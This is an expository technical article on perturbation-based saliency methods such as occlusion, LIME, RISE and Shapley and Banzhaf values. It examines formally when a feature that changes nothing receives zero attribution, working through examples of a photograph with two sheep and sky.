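# Formal properties of perturbation-based saliency methods: when does a feature that changes nothing receive zero?

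## What a perturbation-based saliency method does

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered for one output of a machine-learning model. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each of many labels. Its saliency map assigns a number to every pixel or region, usually displayed as a heat map over the photograph. For models of text or tables, the map assigns a number to each word or column. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls each number an attribution, meaning the contribution of one input feature to one chosen output. A positive attribution indicates evidence for the output, and a negative one indicates evidence against it.

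An example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates what people want from such a map. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and *RISE* tentatively attributes the mistake to a shortage of black sheep in the training images. Without the map, the researchers would have known only that the classifier was wrong.

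Perturbation-based saliency methods hide or alter part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. They work on any model that someone can run, even if its weights are secret. Other methods need access to the model's internals. For example, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes slightly.

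### Removal rule, perturbation distribution, aggregation rule

Every perturbation-based saliency method needs a way to hide parts of the input, a set of parts to hide, and a formula that turns the model's resulting outputs into a saliency map.

The removal rule is the way to hide things. Write $x$ for the input and $m$ for the mask, a vector with one entry per feature: 1 if the feature stays and 0 if it goes. The simplest rule puts a fixed replacement value $b$ (black, grey, an average colour) wherever the mask is 0. Running the model $f$ on the altered input gives the masked score

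$$g(m) = f\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If a feature is a whole region, its mask entry applies to every pixel in the region. A mask of all ones returns the ordinary output $f(x)$, and a mask of all zeros returns $f(b)$. Other rules exist. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set the constant value beside random noise and blurring, and argued that an explanation takes much of its meaning from how one varies the input. A blurred sheep and a grey rectangle are different things to show a classifier.

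The perturbation distribution is the probability distribution over masks, and it determines which masks the model receives and how often. An input with $n$ features has $2^n$ masks, so an image cut into 64 regions has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, too many to run the model on all of them. Occlusion hides one patch at a time, moving through the positions in order. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), randomly chooses how many features to keep, then which ones. Petsiuk and colleagues keep each cell of a coarse grid with a fixed probability, enlarge the grid to the size of the image with smooth interpolation, and shift it by a random number of pixels, so neighbouring pixels tend to be hidden together.

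The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the masked scores into one attribution per feature. It may subtract one score from another, average scores, or fit a linear model to them.

To apply the method to a photograph, someone decides what counts as a feature, draws a few thousand masks, builds an altered photograph for each, and runs the classifier on every one. The aggregation rule needs only the resulting list of masks and their scores. Running the model takes almost all the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues reported about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image network of the time, and Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that could take hours for a single image.

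Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, used a scheme like this to describe 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it studies (a class probability, say, or the model's loss), and how it summarises each feature's effect. They treat the choice of masks as part of the summary. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the perturbation distribution as a separate choice. This division is more useful for studying what an unused feature scores, because the same formula can give such a feature zero with one choice of masks and a large score with another.

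### An image with three regions

Take a photograph with a sheep in region 1, another sheep in region 2 and sky in region 3. A classifier scores "sheep" at 0.9 if region 1 or region 2 is visible, and at 0.1 otherwise. It never uses region 3. In symbols,

$$g(m) = 0.9 - 0.8\,(1-m_1)(1-m_2).$$

The product equals 1 only when both sheep are out of sight, and then the score drops by 0.8. With three regions there are eight masks:

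| Sheep in view | Sky kept | Sky removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $g(1,1,1) = 0.9$ | $g(1,1,0) = 0.9$ |
| Region 1 only | $g(1,0,1) = 0.9$ | $g(1,0,0) = 0.9$ |
| Region 2 only | $g(0,1,1) = 0.9$ | $g(0,1,0) = 0.9$ |
| Neither | $g(0,0,1) = 0.1$ | $g(0,0,0) = 0.1$ |

The two numbers in each row are equal. Removing the sky (region 3) never changes the score, whichever other regions are visible, so the sky is a null feature. The null property requires every null feature to receive an attribution of exactly zero.

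This property matters in practice because people use saliency maps to catch models that rely on the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers concluded that nobody should trust the classifier or its accuracy score. That conclusion depends on the weight on "Posting" coming from the classifier. If the method also gives weight to words that the classifier ignores, a high score on an odd word may come from the method instead.

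For the three-region image, one natural aggregation rule takes the average score over the masks that keep a region and subtracts the average over the masks that remove it. Suppose all eight masks count equally. The four masks that keep region 1 all score 0.9. The four that remove it score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.5, so region 1 gets 0.4. Region 2 gets 0.4 by the same arithmetic. For region 3 both averages are 0.7, so it gets 0.

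That zero is easy to lose. The table below changes one part of the method at a time and leaves the classifier alone.

| Method | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all eight masks, difference of averages | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New removal rule: hiding region 3 also covers region 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New perturbation distribution: regions 1 and 3 always stay or go together | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
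| New aggregation rule: average over the masks that keep the region, with nothing subtracted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The spilling removal rule is a crude approximation of soft-edged masks and wide blurs, which also dim a little of the neighbouring region. This rule changes $g$ itself, and region 3 is no longer a null feature because hiding it also hides a sheep. Its score of 0.2 fairly describes the effect of the masking, even though the classifier still never uses the sky. Whether a feature is null therefore depends on the removal rule as well as on the model.

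The other two changes violate the null property, because $g$ is the same as before and region 3 is still null. When regions 1 and 3 are always kept or removed together, no mask in the supply separates them, so no formula can distinguish them, and the sky receives all the credit due to the sheep. A small sample can cause a similar failure by chance. If independent coin tosses produce only the masks $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,0,0)$, the difference of averages gives the sky 0.8.

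The average without a subtraction fails in a simpler way. It gives the sky (region 3) a value of 0.7, the average score of images in which the sky is visible. Both sheep still rank above the sky here, which may be enough for someone who only wants to find the sheep. But a reader of the map can't tell from 0.7 that the classifier ignores the sky.

### From the grey square to random masks

Researchers explained single predictions by removing features before the approach was used on images. Covert and colleagues list a 2009 method that trained a separate model for each subset of features and split the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A 2010 version replaced the retraining with random sampling.

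For images, the usual starting point is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus presented in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether a classifier had located the object in a picture or was relying on its surroundings, they moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The result depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on one image, and the map focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) records a 2014 variant that uses patches of random pixels instead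 of uniform grey.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which greys out random combinations of image patches instead of one patch at a time. The patches are superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to images closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. For text, the features are words, which are deleted instead of greyed out.

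Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction by a weighted sum of the entries of a binary mask. They proved that only the Shapley values, used as weights, have three properties they considered desirable, and they named the resulting method SHAP. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) instead optimised the mask, searching for the smallest deletion that makes the class score drop sharply. The resulting mask is the saliency map. This method fits the three-part description least well, because the search chooses its masks as it goes instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. It also uses the model's gradients, so it is not a black-box method.

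Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE in 2018 to produce pixel-level maps without using gradients or relying on superpixels as LIME does. The map is an average of random masks, each weighted by the model's score for the masked image. A pixel's value is therefore the average score over the masks that keep it, which is the rule that gave the sky 0.7.

### Present use

All of these methods are still in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, covers occlusion, LIME and RISE on convolutional networks and on newer vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, describes RISE and identifies its main advantage as not needing access to the model's internals.

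This advantage matters more with large language models, because companies sell access to many of them through an interface that returns little besides text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that users of such an interface cannot get gradients or attention weights. They can still perturb the prompt, which works with any model but takes a lot of computation when the output is long. Researchers with access to a model's internals also perturb text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that changes one word of a sentence and measures how the model's internal representation of another word shifts.

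Masking is also used to repair models' errors. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, study models that answer questions about images and sometimes report objects that are not there. They divide the image into regions and use the formula for $g(m)$ above, with the probability of the model's answer as the score and a baseline image as the replacement. They then search for a small set of regions that accounts for the answer. On RePOPE, a test set for hallucinated objects, they report that applying the mask once repaired 94.44% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, both small open models. A high repair rate is good evidence that the selected regions matter to the answer, but weaker evidence about the regions left out, because a fixed-size mask has to exclude most of the image whether or not the model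 uses it.

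## The properties asked of a saliency method

The null property is one of many requirements, called axioms, that researchers have proposed for saliency methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because no experiment they considered could separate three possible reasons for a map to look wrong: the model may be relying on the wrong evidence, the method may misrepresent what the model does, or the altered images may be too unlike the training images for the scores to be meaningful. Whether a method satisfies an axiom can be settled by a proof that covers every model.

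### Shapley's axioms

The oldest axioms come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley about games in which every group $S$ of players has a known payoff $v(S)$. For a saliency method, the players are features, and a group's payoff is the rise in the masked score when only that group is kept, $v(S) = g(1_S) - g(0)$, where $1_S$ is the mask that keeps only the features in $S$. The attribution of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$, and $m^{i\to 1}$ and $m^{i\to 0}$ are the mask $m$ with its entry for feature $i$ set to 1 and 0, respectively.

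| Axiom | Formal statement | Test on the photograph of two sheep and sky |
|---|---|---|
| Null player (the null property) | If $g(m^{i\to 1}) = g(m^{i\to 0})$ for every $m$, then $\phi_i = 0$ | The sky gets 0 |
| Symmetry | If $g(m^{i\to 1,\,j\to 0}) = g(m^{i\to 0,\,j\to 1})$ for every $m$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$ | The two sheep get the same amount |
| Linearity | $\phi_i(\alpha g + \beta h) = \alpha\,\phi_i(g) + \beta\,\phi_i(h)$ | Doubling every masked score doubles every attribution |
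| Efficiency (completeness) | $\sum_i \phi_i = g(1,\dots,1) - g(0,\dots,0)$ | The attributions sum to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ |

In this photograph, the null property, symmetry and efficiency are enough to determine the attributions, which are 0 for the sky and 0.4 for each sheep. Shapley proved that the four axioms together determine the attributions for every possible $g$. These attributions are called the Shapley values.

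Some accounts, including the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, list three axioms instead. The three in lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science are symmetry, linearity and carrier. A carrier is a group $T$ such that no player outside it affects any payoff, and the carrier axiom requires its members' shares to sum to $v(T)$. This axiom implies the null property. If player $i$ is null, the group of all players is a carrier, and so is that group without $i$. The shares in each group sum to the same payoff, so player $i$'s share must be zero.

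Many methods satisfy some of these axioms and break others. The average without a subtraction is symmetric and linear, but it fails the null property because it gave the sky 0.7, and it fails efficiency because its attributions sum to 2.5. A useless method can easily satisfy the null property. For example, a method that returns zero for every feature satisfies the null property, symmetry and linearity, and fails only efficiency.

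### Axioms about the network

Sundararajan and colleagues stated their axioms about the network's function $f$ and a baseline input, which plays the part of the replacement value $b$.

Sensitivity (a) requires that if an input $x$ and a baseline $b$ differ in only one feature and $f(x) \neq f(b)$, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The gradient fails this requirement on the single-input network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $b = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero.

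Sundararajan and colleagues derived sensitivity (a) from completeness, and Sarpong and Commey repeat the derivation in their 2026 survey, but it needs one more assumption. Take $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ with input $(1,0)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The attributions $(0,1)$ sum correctly to 1, yet $x_1$, the only feature that changed, gets zero. To rule this out, a method must also give zero to features whose value equals the baseline. Those features are null when the replacement value is fixed at the baseline, so completeness and the null property together imply sensitivity (a).

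Sensitivity (b) requires $\phi_i = 0$ whenever $f$ does not depend on $x_i$ at all. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) traces this axiom to work by Friedman in 2004, under the name "dummy". One can test a method for this by setting every weight that leads out of one input to zero and checking that the input's attribution is exactly zero.

Implementation invariance requires two networks with equal outputs on all inputs to receive equal attributions. Perturbation methods pass as long as both networks get the same masks, because these methods use nothing but outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that two other methods fail, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards from layer to layer. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this finding. Sarpong and Commey, however, mark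 DeepLIFT as invariant under its "Rescale" rule. A small calculation shows that they are wrong about this. Write $r(t) = \max(0,t)$ and compare

$$f_1 = r\big(r(x_1) - 1 - r(x_2)\big), \qquad f_2 = r\big(r(x_1 - 1) - r(x_2)\big).$$

The two functions agree everywhere. Both rise from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(3,1)$. In $f_1$, the quantity inside the outer $r$ rises from $-1$ to 1, twice as much as the output, so the Rescale rule halves the contributions 3 and $-1$ to give $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $f_2$, that quantity rises from 0 to 1, the same amount as the output, so the rule leaves the contributions at $(2, -1)$.

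### Missingness and consistency

Lundberg and Lee asked for local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is completeness with the starting value written out: $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = f(x)$, where $\phi_0$ is the score with every feature removed.

Missingness sounds like the null property, but it is a different requirement. Let $x'$ be a binary vector that records which features the original input contains. Missingness requires

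$$x'_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0.$$

Missingness requires that a word absent from a text get no credit for the text's classification. For a photograph in which every region is present, $x'$ is all ones and the axiom has no effect. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) also describes missingness as a statement about features that are already missing.

Later papers use the word "missingness" differently. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) uses it for the null-player condition. Sarpong and Commey state it as $x_i = b_i \Rightarrow \phi_i = 0$, which is a special case of the null property under a fixed replacement value, because masking a feature that already equals $b_i$ changes nothing. A claim that a method "satisfies missingness" may mean any of these definitions.

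Consistency compares two models, with masked scores $g$ and $g'$. If

$$g'(m^{i\to 1}) - g'(m^{i\to 0}) \;\ge\; g(m^{i\to 1}) - g(m^{i\to 0}) \quad\text{for every } m,$$

then the attribution of feature $i$ under $g'$ must be at least its attribution under $g$. The test is to change a model so that one feature matters more in every combination, and check that its attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that their three properties lead to the Shapley values without a separate symmetry axiom. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample and concludes that symmetry is necessary. This matters here because the three properties alone don't guarantee the null property either. Suppose a method computes the Shapley values and then moves 0.1 from region 1 to region 3 for every model. Local accuracy holds because the total stays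 the same, and consistency holds because the shift is the same for every model. Missingness doesn't constrain the attributions for a complete photograph. The attributions for the photograph are now 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so the sky receives 0.1 even though it doesn't affect the model's output.

Adding symmetry restores the null property. In a model with constant output, all attributions are equal by symmetry and sum to zero by local accuracy, so each is zero. A null feature in any other model also contributes nothing in any combination, so applying consistency in both directions gives it the same attribution as in the constant model, zero.

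### Input invariance

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that a method's attributions should not change when the input encoding changes in a way that the model cancels out. In the case they studied, two networks satisfy $f_2(x + c) = f_1(x)$ for every input $x$ and some constant vector $c$. Input invariance then requires the attributions for $f_2$ at $x + c$ to equal those for $f_1$ at $x$.

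Their test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a three-layer network with 1,024 units per layer on pixels between 0 and 1. They then built a second network for pixels between $-1$ and 0 by changing only the first layer's constant terms to absorb the shift. Both networks reached 98.3% accuracy. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps.

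Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. It passed the test when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data and failed when the baseline was zero. When Kindermans and colleagues then used an image of a checkered box as the constant vector $c$, integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkered box appeared in the maps.

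Masking with a fixed replacement value has the same weakness. The two networks give equal masked scores if the replacement value changes with the encoding, from $b$ to $b + c$. But if the code always fills with zero, masked pixels become black in the first encoding and white in the second. A black background pixel is then a null feature for one network and possibly an important one for the other, although the two networks classify every digit identically. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) states a related axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the input and the baseline are converted together. For example, a temperature feature must get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

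### Masks as proofs

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues use "completeness" in a sense taken from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can prove no false one. They treat a saliency map as a proof of the statement "the model gives this input label $a$". Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether attributions sum to the right total.

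One scoring procedure keeps a map's $s$ highest-ranked pixels, greys out the rest, and records the model's probability for label $a$. Let $A_a$ be the average of that probability over all values of $s$, and $f_a(x)$ the probability on the full image. The map is $\alpha$-complete if $A_a \ge \alpha f_a(x)$ and $\beta$-sound if $A_a \le f_a(x)/\beta$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at most 1, and values closer to 1 are better. For one photograph, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67. Maps from three saliency methods had averages of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.43, which give completeness scores of 0.97, 1 and 0.64.

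Soundness requires a map for every label, including the wrong ones. For one small picture, a network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. Gupta and colleagues still found a mask for "frog" with an average of 0.71. The positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal, so a masked image that keeps its label is weaker evidence than it seems.

Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the features. The attributions (0.4, 0.4, 0) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.7) rank the three regions identically, so they have the same completeness and soundness scores, though only the first satisfies the null property.

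### Five ways for masking to change nothing

The statement "masking this region left the output unchanged" can mean several things. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of masks the method uses.

| | Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removing feature $i$ alone changes nothing | $g(1,\dots,1) = g(m)$, where $m$ removes only $i$ |
| 2 | Removing $i$ changes nothing, whatever else is missing ($i$ is a null feature) | $g(m^{i\to 1}) = g(m^{i\to 0})$ for all $2^n$ masks |
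| 3 | As condition 2, but only for the masks in use | $g(m) = g(m')$ for all $m, m'$ in $\mathcal{M}$ that differ only in entry $i$ |
| 4 | The model ignores $i$ everywhere | $f(u) = f(w)$ for all inputs $u, w$ that differ only in feature $i$ |
| 5 | No mask in use changes the output (total invariance) | $g(m) = f(x)$ for all $m$ in $\mathcal{M}$ |

Assume a fixed replacement value. Condition 4 implies condition 2, because switching entry $i$ of a mask produces two altered inputs that differ only in feature $i$, and a model that ignores that feature scores them equally. Condition 2 implies condition 1 (let $m$ keep every other feature) and condition 3 (the masks in use are among the $2^n$). Total invariance implies condition 3 for every feature, since all the masks in use give the same score.

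None of the other fourteen implications holds, as the four rows of the table below show. A row with a "yes" under one condition and a "no" under another proves that the first does not imply the second.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sheep and sky, all eight masks in use; the feature is one sheep | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The same photograph and masks; the feature is the sky | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
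| The model outputs the sky's brightness, the sky is pure black, the replacement value is black, and all masks are in use; the feature is the sky | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One sheep and sky with $g = 0.1 + 0.8\,m_1$, and the masks in use hide nothing but the sky; the feature is the sheep | no | no | yes | no | yes |

When there are two sheep, hiding only one leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still visible. Each sheep therefore satisfies condition 1, but is far from null. In the night photograph, masking the sky replaces black with black, so no mask can show that the model depends only on the sky.

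A feature can also be null when its value differs from the replacement value. For example, the model $f(t) = t(1-t)$ outputs 0 at both the input $t = 1$ and the replacement value $t = 0$, but 0.25 at $t = 0.5$.

If condition 1 holds for every possible input, and not just for one photograph, with a single fixed replacement value, then the model ignores feature $i$. If two inputs differ only in feature $i$, removing it turns both into the same altered input. Neither removal changes the score, so the two original inputs have equal scores.

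Condition 3 can hold because there are no pairs of images to compare. Occlusion pairs the full image with each image that lacks one region, so conditions 1 and 3 coincide for occlusion. Random masks almost never produce two images that differ in only one region. With 64 regions and 4,000 masks drawn by fair coin tosses, the expected number of pairs that differ only in a given region is about $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Condition 3 then holds for practically every region, including those the classifier depends on. Methods that use random masks therefore can't find null features by direct comparison, and any guarantee of a zero score has to come from the aggregation rule and the perturbation distribution.

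### Axioms about the model and axioms about its masked scores

The premise of Sensitivity (b) is condition 4, which concerns $f$, whereas the premise of the null property is condition 2, which concerns $g$. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that there are "two functions at work" in Shapley-based explanation, and that an axiom that holds for one may have no natural meaning for the other.

With a fixed replacement value, every feature that the model ignores is also a null feature, so any method with the null property satisfies sensitivity (b). *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves more generally that an ignored feature has a Shapley value of zero whenever the replacement values come from a distribution that does not depend on which features remain. This guarantee fails under conditional fill-in, where condition 4 no longer implies condition 2.

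The converse is false even with a fixed replacement value, as integrated gradients show. The method sets

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt,$$

which is zero whenever $f$ ignores $x_i$, so sensitivity (b) holds. Now take $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. All four masks give a score of 0, so both features are null. The integrals give $\phi_1 = -1/6$ and $\phi_2 = 1/6$, because the straight line runs through inputs that no mask produces. The method has responded to something real in the model, but a reader who takes these numbers as effects of masking will be misled.

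Symmetry also has two versions. Sundararajan and colleagues require equal attributions only if $f$ treats two features alike and the features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Consider $f = \min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the minimum along the whole path. The masked scores are 1 with both features present and 0 otherwise, so under Shapley's symmetry axiom each feature gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

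### How recent surveys order the axioms

Sarpong and Commey list 17 axioms and group them by origin. Four come from Shapley, three from Lundberg and Lee, and six from Sundararajan and colleagues. Two require that a method conserve some quantity as it works backwards through a network, and the last two require that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the attributions. Some of the axioms repeat the same idea. Completeness appears once in each of the first three groups, and the null property, symmetry and linearity each appear in two versions, one for masked scores and one for the model.

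The survey also lists which axioms imply others. Layer-by-layer conservation implies completeness, as the survey claims, only if $f(b) = 0$, because conservation makes the attributions sum to $f(x)$, while completeness requires them to sum to $f(x) - f(b)$. The survey lists no implication between the null property and sensitivity (b), but under a fixed replacement value, the step from condition 4 to condition 2 provides one.

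In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose axioms that require attributions to stay stable under disturbances that might arise in use: small input noise, features that carry the same information, slight retraining of the model, and data drift. They measure stability with the index $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the attributions under a disturbance. They offer the index as a complement to measures of faithfulness. It could not replace those measures, because a method that returns zero for every feature scores a perfect 1.

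### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Kindermans and colleagues point out that nobody can check this directly, because doing so would require knowing how the model reaches its decisions, which is what the explanation is meant to provide. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Lundberg and Lee describe faithfulness in LIME as how closely its linear formula $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i m_i$ fits $g(m)$.

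Satisfying axioms does not guarantee a good fit. Merrick and Taly conclude that it does not guarantee a relevant explanation either, because methods that all claim to satisfy Shapley's axioms can give very different attributions for the same prediction, depending on how they fill in removed features.

The problem remains even when everyone agrees on the removal rule. The classifier for the two-sheep photograph has the same Shapley values, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, as a second classifier whose masked score is $0.1 + 0.4\,m_1 + 0.4\,m_2$, and these values satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms in both cases. The linear formula is exact for the second classifier, but for the original it predicts 0.5 when only one sheep is visible, while the true score is 0.9. The two saliency maps are identical even though hiding one sheep lowers the second classifier's score by 0.4 and leaves the original's unchanged.

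## Methods that average differences: occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf values

The null property is easiest to prove for methods that compare masks in pairs, where the two masks in a pair differ only in feature $i$. Write $g(S)$ for the masked score when the mask keeps only the features in a group $S$. These methods set

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_i(S)\,\big[g(S\cup\{i\}) - g(S)\big],$$

with one weight $w_i(S)$ for every group $S$ that leaves out $i$. If $i$ is a null feature, every bracket is zero, so the sum is zero. The proof assumes nothing about the weights, which may be negative, fail to sum to one, or come from a random draw.

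Conversely, any aggregation rule that is linear in the masked scores and has the null property is a weighted sum of differences. A linear rule has the form $\phi_i = \sum_S c(S)\,g(S)$, summed over all $2^n$ groups. For any group $S$ without $i$, let $g$ equal 1 on $S$ and $S\cup\{i\}$, and 0 on every other group. Feature $i$ is null for this $g$, and its attribution is $c(S) + c(S\cup\{i\})$. The null property requires this sum to be zero, so the two coefficients are equal and opposite, and their terms in the rule combine into a multiple of $g(S\cup\{i\}) - g(S)$. The average without a subtraction, which gave the sky 0.7, has no negative coefficients, so it can't have the null property.

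### Three sets of weights

Occlusion puts all its weight on a single difference. With $N$ for the group of all features,

$$\phi_i^{\text{occ}} = g(N) - g(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls this the counterfactual value because it measures what would happen if $i$ were absent and everything else stayed the same.

The Shapley value comes from revealing the image piece by piece. Start with every feature hidden, reveal the features one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in score when it appears. Averaging over all $n!$ orders gives

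$$\phi_i^{\text{Sh}} = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[g(S\cup\{i\}) - g(S)\big].$$

The weight is the fraction of feature orderings in which the members of $S$ come first and $i$ comes next. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it.

The Banzhaf value gives every group the same weight:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Bz}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \big[g(S\cup\{i\}) - g(S)\big].$$

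The Banzhaf value generalises an index of voting power from the 1960s. Covert and colleagues observe that it equals the difference of averages with all masks weighted equally. This rule gave the two sheep in the photograph attributions of 0.4 each and the sky 0.

The table below applies all three methods to region 1, which contains a sheep.

| Other regions kept | Change when region 1 appears | Occlusion weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
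|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Region 2 (sheep) | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Region 3 (sky) | 0.8 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Regions 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Weighted sum | | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Region 2 gets the same numbers by symmetry. For the sky, all four changes are zero. The attributions are (0, 0, 0) for occlusion and (0.4, 0.4, 0) for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. A standard objection to occlusion is that it gives zero to features that matter, such as the two sheep here. These zeros are consistent with the null property, which applies only to features that change nothing.

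The Shapley value gives each group size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each group the same weight, and most groups are of middling size. For an image cut into 64 regions, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on groups that keep between 24 and 39 of the other 63 regions, compared with 25% of the Shapley weight. The Banzhaf value therefore mostly describes how the model responds to half-hidden images, while the Shapley value gives more weight to nearly complete and nearly empty ones.

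The three methods agree if the score is additive, $g(S) = a_0 + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$. Every difference for feature $i$ is then $a_i$, and each method's weights sum to one, so all three methods assign it $a_i$. This contradicts the proposition in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) that leave-one-out values, which occlusion computes, can be Shapley values only if no feature contributes anything to a group smaller than the set of all other features.

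Ancona and colleagues give a formula for occlusion that shows why it has the null property and integrated gradients does not. If the replacement value is zero, occlusion equals the feature's value times the average gradient as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value, whereas integrated gradients moves all the features together. For $f = x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, moving $x_1$ alone gives $\int_0^1 (1-2t)\,dt = 0$, because both ends of the path are masked inputs with equal scores. Integrated gradients, which follows the straight line from $(0,0)$, gave $x_1$ a value of $-1/6$.

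### Completeness and the choice of weights

The Shapley value satisfies completeness. For any order of adding the features, the changes in score sum to the final score minus the starting score, $g(N) - g(\emptyset)$, because each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Averaging the changes over orders keeps this total the same.

Occlusion and Banzhaf values do not have this guarantee. In this example, an image has three regions, and a classifier outputs 1 if enough of them are visible and 0 otherwise. The regions' scores should add up to 1 in every row.

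| Output is 1 when | Occlusion, each region (total) | Shapley, each region (total) | Banzhaf, each region (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are visible | 1 (3) | 1/3 (1) | 1/4 (3/4) |
| At least two are visible | 0 (0) | 1/3 (1) | 1/2 (3/2) |
| At least one is visible | 0 (0) | 1/3 (1) | 1/4 (3/4) |

Banzhaf values can sum to less or more than the model's output. If the output is 1 when all ten regions are present and 0 otherwise, each region gets $1/512$, and the attributions sum to about 0.02. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values still often rank features much as Shapley values do. The wrong total may not matter for ranking, but it means the values are not shares of the output.

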